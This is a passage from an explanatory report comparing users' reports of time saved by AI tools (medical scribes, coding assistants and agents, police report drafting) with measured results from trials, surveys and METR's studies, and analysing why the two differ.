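For every eight hours of scheduled patient time, adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation (95% interval 13.7 to 18.3) and 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system overall (9.1 to 17.7). Time in the system outside working hours fell by 3.1 minutes, with an interval from 6.8 fewer to 0.5 more.

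Some press summaries, including Shroff (2026), *Ambient artificial intelligence scribes reduce clinician documentation time*, reported a saving of 16 minutes per visit, when the figure was 16 minutes per eight hours of patients. Adopters had been spending 2.68 hours (161 minutes) on documentation per eight hours of patients. A doctor who sees 16 patients in that time spends about ten minutes on each note, so saving 16 minutes per visit is impossible in a normal clinic. The real saving for that doctor is one minute per visit, about 10% of the documentation time. The error makes a modest result look close to what advertisements claim, and a manager could catch it by multiplying the reported saving by the number of visits.

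In the unadjusted averages, adopters' documentation time fell by about seven minutes, while non-adopters' time rose by about seven. Roughly half of the apparent saving therefore depends on assuming that adopters would otherwise have slowed down as much as their colleagues did. The two groups mostly moved in parallel before adoption, which supports that assumption. The averages somewhat understate the adopters' own improvement, because the "after" period starts when the first clinician at each site got a scribe, and many adopters started later.

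Similarly, adopters gained half a visit a week only relative to non-adopters. They went from seeing 28.2 patients a week to 26.8, but non-adopters' numbers fell further.

Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half their visits saved 27 minutes of documentation, compared with 10 for the rest. Regular use may have caused the larger saving, or clinicians may have kept using the scribe because it worked for them. The 37 trainee doctors who adopted a scribe seem to have saved 94 minutes, but that figure deserves even less trust. Before adopting it, they spent 6.2 hours on documentation per eight scheduled hours, compared with 5.0 for other trainees, and afterwards both groups spent about 4.9. Trainees who sign up when their documentation time is unusually high would probably see it fall even without a scribe.

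The finding on evening work is also less settled than the headline suggests. When Rotenstein and colleagues used a newer method suited to staggered adoption, as in the Chicago reanalysis, they did find a decrease. *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial of two scribes at Duke University, found evening work largely unchanged. If scribes reduce work at home, they probably do so by only minutes.

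Direct observation shows similar savings in documentation time. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan and Heng, 2026), observers timed 169 consultations by nine doctors in Singapore, because record-system timestamps can miss work done outside the system. Documentation took 4.5 minutes per consultation with the scribe and 5.3 without it. Total time per patient did not change significantly.

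### Relief or expectation?

The JAMA study did not measure burnout. Its senior author, Rebecca Mishuris, said in a statement carried by HealthDay's *AI scribe use modestly reduces clinical documentation time* that the time savings are unlikely to fully account for the changes in burnout that other studies found. A scribe may also help because the doctor no longer has to remember everything the patient said, or can look at the patient instead of the screen. Some of the relief may come from expecting the tool to help.

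Exhaustion is a feeling, so researchers can measure it only by asking doctors. A hospital can count resignations and sick days, but these are rare and have many causes, and a doctor can be exhausted for years without taking a day off. The question is also fairer than the one in the UCSF survey, which required doctors to compare their notes with ones they never wrote. A doctor rating her own exhaustion reports only her present state, and in a randomized trial researchers can compare the ratings of doctors who use the AI tool with those of a control group.

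Expectations can still bias a randomized trial, because doctors know whether software is drafting their notes. The trial registry ISRCTN lists the UCLA trial as unmasked. Doctors who hope to keep the tool may answer generously, and disappointment may lead those still waiting for it to rate their work more harshly, which also widens the gap between the groups. Everyone in the Wisconsin trial had volunteered because they wanted a scribe.

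A trial from August 2026 strengthens this suspicion. Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) describes a randomized test of software that summarizes a patient's chart, run by a team that included several of the UCLA researchers. For 90 days, the 284 clinicians either had access to the tool or worked as usual. Those with access interacted with only 14% of the summaries, and with 10.5% by the third month. The tool saved 1.2 seconds per charting encounter. Yet task load fell by 27 points out of 400 and work exhaustion by 0.24 points, nearly as much as with the UCLA scribes. If half the clinicians had the tool, each opened about 75 summaries in three months, roughly one per working day. It is hard to see how such light use could relieve a doctor about as much as a program that writes the notes.

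But enthusiasm alone is a poor explanation for the same trial's result, because clinicians rated the tool badly and 57% raised concerns about inaccuracy or other limitations. Perhaps the few summaries they opened were for the longest and most dreaded charts. Disappointment in the control group would also explain the result, even if no one liked the software.

Three observations support the view that the relief is real. In Wisconsin, the reduction in burnout lasted throughout the trial, whereas excitement about a new tool should fade. However, the last group had the scribe for only about 12 weeks. In Singapore, observers recorded doctors making eye contact for 77% of the consultation with the scribe and 70% without it, which fits what doctors say about attention. The comparison was not randomized, and the doctors knew they were being observed. Patients interviewed in Wisconsin also said that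 clinicians seemed more present.

Duke's trial suggests a way to keep participants' expectations roughly constant. Its 160 volunteers each used both scribes in random order, so they always had a new AI tool. One product scored higher on satisfaction and saved about three more minutes a day, but the two did not differ meaningfully on burnout. This design can show which product is better, but not whether either is better than having no scribe, because every participant had one.

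Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, pooled three studies and found that AI scribes cut work exhaustion by 0.35 points (0.12 to 0.58). They rated the evidence on burnout as low in certainty because the studies were few and the users were volunteers. Their prediction interval, which estimates the effect in a new hospital, runs from a fall of 1.03 points to a rise of 0.33. A hospital that mainly wants to reduce its doctors' exhaustion can reasonably buy a scribe on this evidence, provided it surveys them again a year later. The evidence that scribes let hospitals see more patients is much weaker. Yesil (2026), in *AI Discharge Summaries Cut Physician Cognitive Fatigue*, similarly found that software that drafts discharge summaries reduces burnout but saves barely three minutes per summary.

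### What the notes get wrong

Doctors in a trial at UCLA reported that clinically significant inaccuracies appeared "occasionally", with average ratings of 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale. The most common were omissions and wrong pronouns. The trial recorded one mild adverse event in roughly 15,000 scribed visits. That result is compatible with a true rate as high as one in 2,700, and it includes only harm that somebody noticed and reported. Omissions are especially easy to miss because doctors notice them only if they remember the missing fact, and doctors use the tool partly so that they don't have to remember.

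The Wisconsin team had a language model grade 7,966 notes on a five-point scale instead of relying on doctors to notice errors. The notes averaged 4.99 for comprehensibility and 4.44 for accuracy. The accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 0.93, which is possible only if some notes scored below 4. Those are the notes that could hurt a patient, and the average doesn't show how many there were. A grader working from the transcript would also miss transcription errors.

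In a separate sample of 6,110 notes, diagnosis codes matched the final bill better when clinicians had used the scribe, scoring 6.9 out of 10 compared with 5.9 without it. Clinicians chose which visits to scribe, so easier visits may account for part of the gap. A good match also makes a note easier to bill for, but it doesn't make the note a more accurate account of the patient.

Testimonials tend to leave out the time doctors spend checking the drafts. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, a study of 17 family doctors, found that they spent a nontrivial amount of time tidying drafts before filing them. They had also begun to speak for the scribe's benefit as well as the patient's, much as Manchester's officers learned to describe scenes aloud. The UCSF researchers expect editing to get quicker as the tools improve and doctors come to trust them. Time in notes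 would also fall if doctors read the drafts less carefully, so a hospital whose time savings grow in the second year would have to compare a sample of signed notes with the recordings to find out why.

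## Software developers' estimates of their own speed

Few of the studies of police officers and doctors asked users to estimate how much time a tool had saved them, so users' beliefs are hard to compare with the measured effect. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, made that comparison with programmers in early 2025. It asked them to forecast the time they would save, asked them to estimate the saving after they had finished, and measured the actual effect on the same people in a randomized trial.

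### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. METR, which ran the study, paid them $150 an hour.

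Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and broke up any likely to take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. After they made the forecasts, a simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Anthropic models that were among the best available at the time.

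Because developers defined the tasks before random assignment, AI could not change what counted as a unit of work. Earlier field experiments counted lines of code or pull requests, which are proposed changes that other developers review before adding them to a project. Those counts rise if the AI writes wordier code or developers submit the same work in smaller pieces. In METR's trial, developers produced 47% more lines per forecast hour when they could use AI, so counting lines would have shown a large gain.

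Developers' measured times averaged 34% longer with AI, but the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by how long developers had expected them to take without it. A regression that adjusted for this estimated a 19% increase, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. For a task that takes two hours without AI, those estimates amount to 91 and 96 minutes with AI, while the measured result amounts to about 143 minutes. METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, all outside the study, to predict the result. They expected savings of 39% and 38% respectively, so both groups were further off than the developers.

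The lower end of the interval is close to zero, so the slowdown is only moderately certain. But even a 2% slowdown is 22 percentage points from the time saving the developers believed they had made, so the evidence that they misjudged the tools is much stronger than the evidence that the tools slowed them down.

The developers could generally tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the time the tasks took, with or without AI. But they could not observe how long the same task would have taken under the other condition. The trial relied on their own reports of how long they had worked, though METR also had screen recordings of much of the work. If developers shaded their reports toward their belief that AI saved time, the true slowdown was larger than 19%.

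The recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. One said he had "wasted at least an hour" on a task before discarding everything the AI had produced.

Another participant, the only active maintainer of a million-line project that imitates a web browser, published his own account after the results came out. Over a month of weekends, he had worked on 19 tasks, nine of them with AI. One of the nine took him more than four hours instead of the 30 minutes he had forecast. He wondered whether the tasks assigned to AI had happened to be unlucky ones, but decided he could not tell from single tasks, since his forecasts for work without AI had also been wrong in both directions. He found that getting the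 AI to write repetitive tests was like a game, and more fun than writing them himself, but he doubted that it was faster, because he kept having to correct code that ignored the project's conventions. He already knew the trial's result when he wrote this, so his account helps to explain the mistaken belief but is not independent evidence of a slowdown.

Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code. The developers were wrong about the average saving, but they seem to have been right that AI helped most with unfamiliar work, since the slowdown was larger on tasks they already knew well. One developer using a particular programming feature for the first time thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI.

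### Why the second trial broke down

By August 2025, many developers had switched to agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can work through a whole task on their own, and METR began a second trial. It enrolled 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, METR (2026) announced that the results were unreliable.

| Developers | Trial | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
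|---|---|---|---|
| The original 16 | February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 who returned | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning developers' result differs from the 2025 result by about 2.3 standard errors on a logarithmic scale, treating the two trials as independent. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, although the second result does not include six of the original developers.

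The trial does not show whether the new recruits or the returning developers gained more, because the recruits' interval lies entirely inside that of the returning developers. The recruits appear to have gained less, which fits poorly with the popular theory, conjectured by Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) in *Vibe Coding*, that AI speeds up work on new code and that the gain shrinks or reverses on mature code. Under that theory the recruits should have gained more, because their projects included smaller and newer ones.

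Both estimates probably understate the saving because of what developers kept out of the trial. More of them than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Here is an invented developer who does the same:

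| Task | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Submitted to the trial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a subtle bug in her own code | 2 | 2.4 | Yes |
| Redesign a central function | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Update the documentation | 2 | 1.6 | Yes |
| Write tests for an old module | 4 | 2 | No |
| Build a tool to convert old files | 8 | 2 | No |
| **All five tasks** | **20** | **12** | |
| **Submitted tasks only** | **8** | **8** | |

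Suppose AI cuts a developer's work from 20 hours to 12, a saving of 40%, but the three tasks she submits to a trial take eight hours with or without it. Even with perfect randomization, the trial would estimate a saving of zero. Recruiting a thousand developers like her would only narrow the confidence interval around that wrong estimate.

Some developers left submitted tasks unfinished when the toss ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This biases the comparison even among submitted tasks. Suppose the invented developer had submitted the conversion tool. With AI, she finishes it and the trial records two hours, but without AI she gives up, and the eight hours it would have taken never enter the data. The recorded average time without AI is then too short, which again hides some of the saving.

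Agents also made time harder to record. A developer who sets an agent to work on one task and does another while waiting has no obvious way to divide the time between them. Counting all of it toward both tasks would make AI-assisted work look slower than it is.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some developers off, but it attributed most of the refusals to higher expectations of AI. It thought developers were probably gaining more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that the trial was only very weak evidence of how much more.

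The users' enthusiasm reflected information missing from the trial. Refusing to work without AI is better evidence than praising it in a survey, because developers who refused gave up pay. At $50 an hour, the extra 18 hours on the 20-hour task would have paid $900, and the developer still kept such tasks out of the trial. METR's assumption that AI helped most with the missing tasks is also reasonable, because the developers in the first trial seem to have known where it helped.

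But people can want a tool for reasons other than speed. One developer compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber, which could describe effort as much as time. Many participants in the first trial kept using Cursor even though it had probably slowed them down. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers at one company, 51% of those using coding agents said the agents had lowered their mental load and 31% said the agents had raised it. These ratings were almost unrelated to the hours the engineers thought they had saved (correlation 0.11).

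### Three times the speed, less than twice the value

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three ways by what factor AI had increased the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2.

Both answers can be accurate, because AI changes which tasks people take on. Suppose a developer works 40 hours a week and, without AI, fixes 20 bugs at two hours each. With AI, each bug takes 1.6 hours, so the same 20 take 32 hours. She spends the other eight hours building four dashboards, which take two hours each with AI and would take 20 by hand. Her team finds a dashboard as useful as two bug fixes, so she would never have built one by hand, and it has no need for a fifth. There are three ways to calculate her gain,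 or "uplift":

- On her old tasks, she is 40 ÷ 32 = 1.25 times as fast.
- The value of her week has risen from 20 bug fixes to the equivalent of 28, or 1.4 times.
- Her new mix of tasks would have taken 40 + 80 = 120 hours by hand, so on those tasks she is 3 times as fast.

In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) sets out the general rule, which holds under some simplifying assumptions:

*uplift on old tasks* ≤ *uplift in value* ≤ *uplift on new tasks*

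The first inequality holds because she could have kept her old mix of tasks and done more of it, so she would change only if the new mix were worth at least as much. The second holds because she skipped the dashboards when they took 20 hours each, so they were worth less than 20 hours of her time. Counting them as 20 hours saved exaggerates the gain. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, use the term "Cadillac tasks" for cases where the uplift on new tasks is far greater than the uplift in value.

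A user who says "that would have taken me a week" is usually describing a task they would not have done without AI, so even if the week is estimated correctly, the time saved is an upper limit on what the employer gained. The mix of tasks in METR's trials was probably between what developers do without AI and what they do with it, since they chose their tasks knowing they would have AI for about half of them.

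The survey's answers may also be too high for simpler reasons. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and keen users of AI may have been more willing to reply. METR looked closely at the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It was confident that two of them, whose public work it could see, had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two more and had too little information to judge another two. The seventh seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was better described as a gain in speed or quantity than in value.

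METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. They knew about the 2025 trial, so they may have corrected for their own optimism, or overcorrected. METR recommends that AI companies survey managers or productivity researchers instead of the workers. Managers may well be better placed to compare employees, but Manchester's police supervisors were more impressed by Draft One than the officers were, so managers' answers would need checking too.

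The gap between opinion and measurement also appears outside METR's work. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed studies of AI coding assistants and found that opinions were largely positive, while objective and statistically tested results included many more neutral and negative findings. The studies were also hard to compare because researchers used 187 different productivity indicators, typically about five per study.

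### Designs that developers might accept

One remedy METR lists is giving everyone the same task, so that nobody can hold back the work that suits AI. This also removes the differences in difficulty that the first trial had to adjust for. But developers working on someone else's code lack the familiarity that seems to have made AI less useful in 2025, so such a trial may overstate how much AI helps experts on their own projects. Some people will also still refuse to do the task without AI.

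Higher pay would bring back some of the developers who refused. If the second trial's tasks averaged two hours, as in the first, paying for 800 of them would cost $240,000 at the old rate and $80,000 at the new one. The pay needed will also keep rising as the tools improve, because developers will give up more by working without them.

Developers who would not give up AI for half of their work over several months might do so in an intensive week-long trial. But each person completes few tasks in a week, so the confidence intervals will be wide unless many people take part, and the trial will leave out long projects.

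Randomizing by person means that each developer uses AI for every task or for none, so developers gain less from choosing which tasks to submit. METR expects more people to refuse to take part, since half of them would have to give up AI completely. METR also could not compare the same developer's speed with and without AI. If developers' average speeds, adjusted for task difficulty, had a standard deviation of 40%, a trial of 57 people split evenly would have a 95% interval extending about 21 percentage points to either side of the estimate, even with perfect measurements of each person's speed.

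Washington's police department could randomly assign body cameras to individual officers because those who had to wait had never had one. Most software companies can no longer do this for AI as a whole, but they can still randomize each new tool if the control group keeps the old one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

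Nobody in the pilot had to work without AI, which removed the main reason for refusing. But the 1.8 is the newer model's advantage over the older one on a single task. Calculating the gain over working by hand would require knowing how much the older model helped, which the second trial failed to establish.

Shore (2026), in *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed*, adapts METR's original design for ordinary companies. Developers estimate each task before it is randomly assigned to either heavy use of expensive AI or "a sprinkling of cheap AI". Because both kinds of task are done over the same weeks, other improvements, such as simpler approval processes, are not mistaken for effects of AI. For a manager deciding whether to buy the expensive licences, this comparison is more useful than one with no AI. Developers who dislike the cheap option could still hold tasks back, so the company should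 draw tasks from its existing backlog instead of asking for volunteers.

### Where the question stands in December 2026

The 19% slowdown was measured with AI tools from early 2025. Most developers are probably faster with current agents than without AI, but estimates of how much faster depend heavily on what researchers count.

The largest recent measurement comes from Microsoft, which gave its engineers access to two agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, in early 2026. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, estimate that engineers who adopted either agent merged 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). If pull requests stayed the same size and engineers worked the same hours, each pull request took about 19% less time. The gain did not clearly fade over four months.

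The engineers chose whether to adopt the tools. The researchers estimated what adopters would have produced without the tools from the output of colleagues who never tried either one, based on how the two groups' output had moved together over the previous 15 months. As a check, they ran the same analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025 and found no effect (−1.1%, interval −10.6% to +8.6%). This suggests that the method does not produce spurious gains, but the check cannot rule out that some engineers started using an agent in January because they had a busy project ahead.

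Engineers also merged 50% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on five or more days than in weeks when they didn't use one. This is weaker evidence because engineers have more occasions to use an agent when they have a lot of code to write, and the researchers call the result an association. They disclose that they work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells AI tools. Microsoft's engineers already had older versions of Copilot, so this study, like METR's pilot, measures what newer AI adds to older AI.

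Anthropic claims much larger gains, saying that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this figure, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with the modeling assumptions and the conclusion. The 2025 trial casts doubt on the assumption about conciseness, because AI increased the amount of code in that trial even though the tasks took longer.

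METR also spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders cannot easily check these figures because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

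## Why users' reports and measured results differ

The developers in METR's first trial believed AI had made them 20% faster, when it had slowed them by about 19%. The police and hospital cases show similar gaps, and no single cause explains them all. Some users misjudge their own work. Others judge it correctly but are not typical users, or their employer bought the tool at an unusual time. Sometimes the user's report and the trial's result are both correct because they describe different things.

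### Less effort felt as less time

To explain the difference in Manchester, Lieutenant Barter told Proof News that a lighter mental load "feels like time savings". Experiments show at least that people can find a task easier without finishing it significantly faster. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had people do short tasks, such as naming five Olympic medalists, either alone or with a chatbot. The tasks took 94 seconds alone and 86 with the chatbot, a difference that was not statistically significant. Rated effort was about a quarter lower with the chatbot, at 1.74 versus 2.36 on a seven-point scale. On the easiest versions, people took ten seconds longer with the chatbot.

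In a related experiment in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found only a weak correlation (0.26) between how long a task took and how much effort it seemed to take, so perceived effort is a poor guide to time spent.

It is less certain that people judge time that way. *Cognitive Load Affects Duration Judgments* (Block, Hancock and Zakay, 2010) pooled 117 experiments and found that mentally demanding work seems longer in hindsight if people didn't know beforehand that they would have to estimate its length. A tool that eases the work should then make it seem shorter. But the effect reverses when people know in advance that they will have to give an estimate, as an officer does when the chief wants a verdict on a pilot. Easier work should then seem longer, and users should underestimate the time saved. *Cognitive effects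 on experienced duration and speed of time*, a later study of tasks lasting 45 or 90 seconds, did not reproduce this reversal for working-memory load.

At UCLA, doctors using the DAX scribe reported less strain but saved no detectable time on notes. If Barter's explanation is right, the users whose effort fell most should also report the largest time savings, regardless of the time logged. But among the engineers at one software company, ratings of mental load were almost unrelated to the hours they thought they had saved, which is evidence against Barter's explanation. Reduced effort may still explain why people enjoy these tools and keep using them.

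### Expecting help

People can also believe that an AI helps them before they have used it. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), researchers told 75 people that an AI would read their heart rate and emotions through a webcam and adjust the difficulty of word puzzles. There was no AI, and the puzzles did not adapt. Participants expected to solve about 24 of 40 puzzles with the AI and 21 without it. They solved 61% either way, but afterwards rated their performance higher with the supposed AI. In an earlier experiment with 255 people, the same webcam story had no significant effect on ratings, although a simpler story about an AI that responded to mistakes did.

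Warnings may do little to lower such expectations. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*, told some participants that an AI system was unreliable and risky and had worsened earlier users' performance. These participants still expected it to help them tell similar letters apart, as did people who were told it was reliable. This AI was also imaginary. A second, online study of 95 people also found that the negative description did not lower expectations.

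People may expect more of a tool because it is labeled as AI, yet rate it no higher after using it. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) reports an experiment in which 28 students used an ordinary computer mouse and were sometimes told that AI was assisting it. The students expected to do better with the "AI" mouse, but after using it they rated its usability and their workload about the same as without the label. Their speed and accuracy did not change either. With 28 people, the study could have missed a small effect. The result also may not apply to AI report-writing tools, because a mouse shows its user within a second whether a click landed, while an officer who writes a report with AI never sees how long the same report would have taken by hand.

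Yu and colleagues found that people overestimated how much time a chatbot would save them. One group predicted how long the tasks would take, and another group did them. The predictions for working alone were close, at 99 seconds against an actual 94. With the chatbot, people predicted 43 seconds, half the actual time. They therefore expected the chatbot to save 56 seconds, but the actual saving was about 8. They expected a highly intelligent human helper to save only about 11 seconds.

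Using the tool did not correct the belief that it was faster. Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do two tasks either with the chatbot or alone, then let them choose whether to use it on two easy ones. People who had started with the chatbot used it on 45% of the later tasks, compared with 28% for those who had started alone, and were more inclined to think it was faster. METR's developers also hardly changed their minds after using the tools.

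The best way to tell whether users' praise comes from expectation or reduced effort is to ask people who have never used the tool. It can't have made their work easier, so if they praise it as warmly as users do, their praise reflects what they expected. Manchester's small survey suggests that expectation explains the praise better than reduced effort does, because officers without Draft One thought about as well of it as its users did.

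### Successes that stick in the memory

In 1973, psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A robbery ten feet from a predicted location, like the one that prompted the Plainfield sergeant's praise, comes to mind more easily than a block where nothing happened.

An officer responsible for four marked blocks on each of 200 shifts a year would cover 800 predictions. At Plainfield's rate of roughly one match in 236, three or four of them would come true. That would give her a success to describe every few months, and she would have no reason to remember the rest.

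Memorable failures distort judgment in the same way. For example, two Philadelphia officers faulted the software because a homicide happened one block outside a marked cell.

A researcher can test whether memory is responsible by asking users for their last ten uses instead of the first ones that come to mind. If the last ten are much less impressive than the ones that come to mind first, users are remembering selectively. Neither expectation nor reduced effort would produce that difference, since both should affect a user's opinion of every case.

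### Work that nobody counts

Sergeant Gilmore's eight-second estimate in Oklahoma City left out the time spent checking. *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (Abou Khamis, Assal and Matrawy, 2026) reports the same kind of estimate from interviews with 14 system administrators and other IT workers. One said that setting up a workflow would take three or four days by hand, but that AI supplied the code and steps in 15 to 30 minutes. The interviewees also described writing several prompts for one task, explaining the context repeatedly, and testing the output. The estimate therefore compares the time AI takes to produce code with the time a person takes to get the workflow running.

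These extra steps can take longer than the part people notice. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the chatbot took about three seconds to answer, but writing the prompt took 49 seconds and dealing with the answer took 38 seconds. Becker and colleagues found from screen recordings of METR's first trial that developers spent 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. A developer who thinks only of the moment when the code appears leaves out all of this time.

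Users can also be wrong about how long the work took by hand, because they have to remember or guess. Hart, Warren and Edwards (2025), in *Time-on-task estimation for tasks lasting hours spread over multiple days*, compared 33 programming students' estimates of their homework time with logs of their keystrokes. The median estimate was 1.45 hours for every hour logged, and students overestimated 78% of the time, though most had said they could remember how long they worked. Some of the excess may be time spent reading or thinking away from the keyboard.

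A percentage saving stays accurate if a user misjudges both times by the same proportion. If a report takes 40 minutes by hand and 36 with a tool, the saving is 10%. An officer who overestimates both by 45% remembers 58 and 52 minutes, and still reports a saving of 10%. But if she times the new method with a clock and relies on memory for the old one, she compares 58 with 36 and reports a saving of 38%. Most testimonials likewise compare a fresh figure for the tool with an old impression of the work without it. That impression may also get worse. Several of the IT workers had begun to judge their manual work by the AI's pace, and one found going back to manual research frustrating.

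Timing each step can show whether uncounted work explains the gap. If it does, prompting, checking and correcting should take about as long as the time users report saving. Hertfordshire's figures come close to such a test, because most of the extra time with the ADA tool was spent on paperwork after the call, when officers corrected the draft.

### Who gets heard

AI enthusiasts are more likely to answer a survey about AI. In its survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that heavier and more experienced users of AI reported larger gains. If these users replied more often, the typical worker gained less than the median gain reported in the survey.

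Enthusiasts can also distort trials by staying out of them. One developer from METR's first trial was torn between helping with the second and continuing to use AI. When enthusiasts stay out, surveys overrepresent the people who gain most from AI and trials underrepresent them, which widens the gap between reported and measured results. To check for this, researchers can compare volunteers with everyone else on something they can observe for both groups, such as how often people use the tool.

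Vendors deliberately choose which customers to quote. Suppose a tool does nothing, and 100 police departments each compare their report times before and after buying it. The results vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The department with the best result will typically record a time saving of about 25%, and the best five will average about 20%. A vendor can quote these five accurately and still make the tool look effective.

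The average result across all 100 customers would be close to zero, which would reveal the selective quotation. Such selection is probably not the whole explanation for Draft One, since Axon also cites a total from many agencies.

Few customers have the measurements they would need to contradict a vendor. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (Giray, Demirörs and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 204 software practitioners in 38 countries. The practitioners widely reported faster work and better quality, but most of their organizations had no objective measure of either.

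### Buying when the problem peaks

A police chief is most likely to buy a burglary tool after a bad month for burglaries. In a hypothetical city with 100 identical beats, each averaging 10 burglaries a month, chance alone makes the monthly counts vary, with a standard deviation of about √10, or 3.2. In March, the ten worst beats have about 15 or 16 burglaries each, and the chief gives them the tool. In April they return to about 10, a drop of a little over a third. The drop would have been just as large without the tool, because those beats had high counts in March only by chance.

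Real beats are not identical, so some of the worst ones in March really are worse. The usual formula for what to expect is

*next month* = *city average* + r × (*this month* − *city average*)

where r is the share of the variation between beats that lasts. In the city of identical beats, r is zero and the whole excess disappears. If the beats' underlying rates vary as much as chance does, r is 0.5. The ten worst beats then have about 18 burglaries in March and 14 in April, a fall of 22%. Choosing beats by a full year's burglaries also shrinks the illusion. In the identical city, the ten worst over a year would have about 139 burglaries each instead of 120, so the false improvement would be about 14%.

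In the same city, the ten beats that just missed getting the tool had about 13 burglaries each in March, and they also return to 10, a fall of about a quarter without the tool. An effect of the tool would appear only as a difference between the two groups beyond what their March figures predict.

The clearest likely example among the real cases is the trainee doctors who spent much more time on documentation than their colleagues before they adopted an AI scribe, and about the same amount afterwards. Atlanta's first PredPol zones may be another.

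Purchases on a fixed schedule avoid this bias. According to Proof News, the police department in Kennewick, Washington, had a contract for body cameras and Tasers that was about to expire, and a new one cost about the same with or without AI. If Kennewick ever turns on the AI features, it will have no particular reason to do so in a bad month.

### Answers to different questions

Suppose a police report takes 55 minutes, with 15 spent on the narrative and 40 on data entry and everything else. With a drafting tool, the officer finishes the narrative in five minutes, including checking. She correctly says the tool has cut her writing time by two thirds. But the whole report now takes 45 minutes, a saving of only 18%. The Manchester trial timed the whole report, and 18% is within its confidence interval.

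Other users describe something the trial was not designed to measure. The Philadelphia officer who enjoyed patrolling unfamiliar streets was talking about her job, while the experiment counted property crimes. A police chief who praises gunshot detection may be thinking of one wounded person nobody had reported, while auditors count the share of all alerts that police could confirm. Some of METR's developers said that the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote, which a measure of hours does not capture.

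Improvements in AI tools may also explain part of the gap between surveys and experiments. METR points out that, apart from its own trials, the most relevant experiments on AI and productivity mostly date from 2024 or earlier, while the comparable surveys date from 2025 or later, when the tools were much better. As of May 2026, METR knew of only one study, its own, that had collected both survey and experimental evidence from the same people on the same outcome.

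A trial can settle the disagreement by measuring what the user claimed. If the time the officer spends on the narrative falls by two thirds, she judged correctly, and the only remaining dispute is whether that saving is worth paying for. If the time does not fall, she misjudged it, and the difference between her report and the measured results has some other cause.

### What practitioners knew that the trials missed

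Judged by crime totals alone, prediction maps would have seemed barely to work in Shreveport. RAND's evaluators learned by watching and talking to the police that the patrols had not gone as planned, so the result partly reflected how the patrols were staffed.

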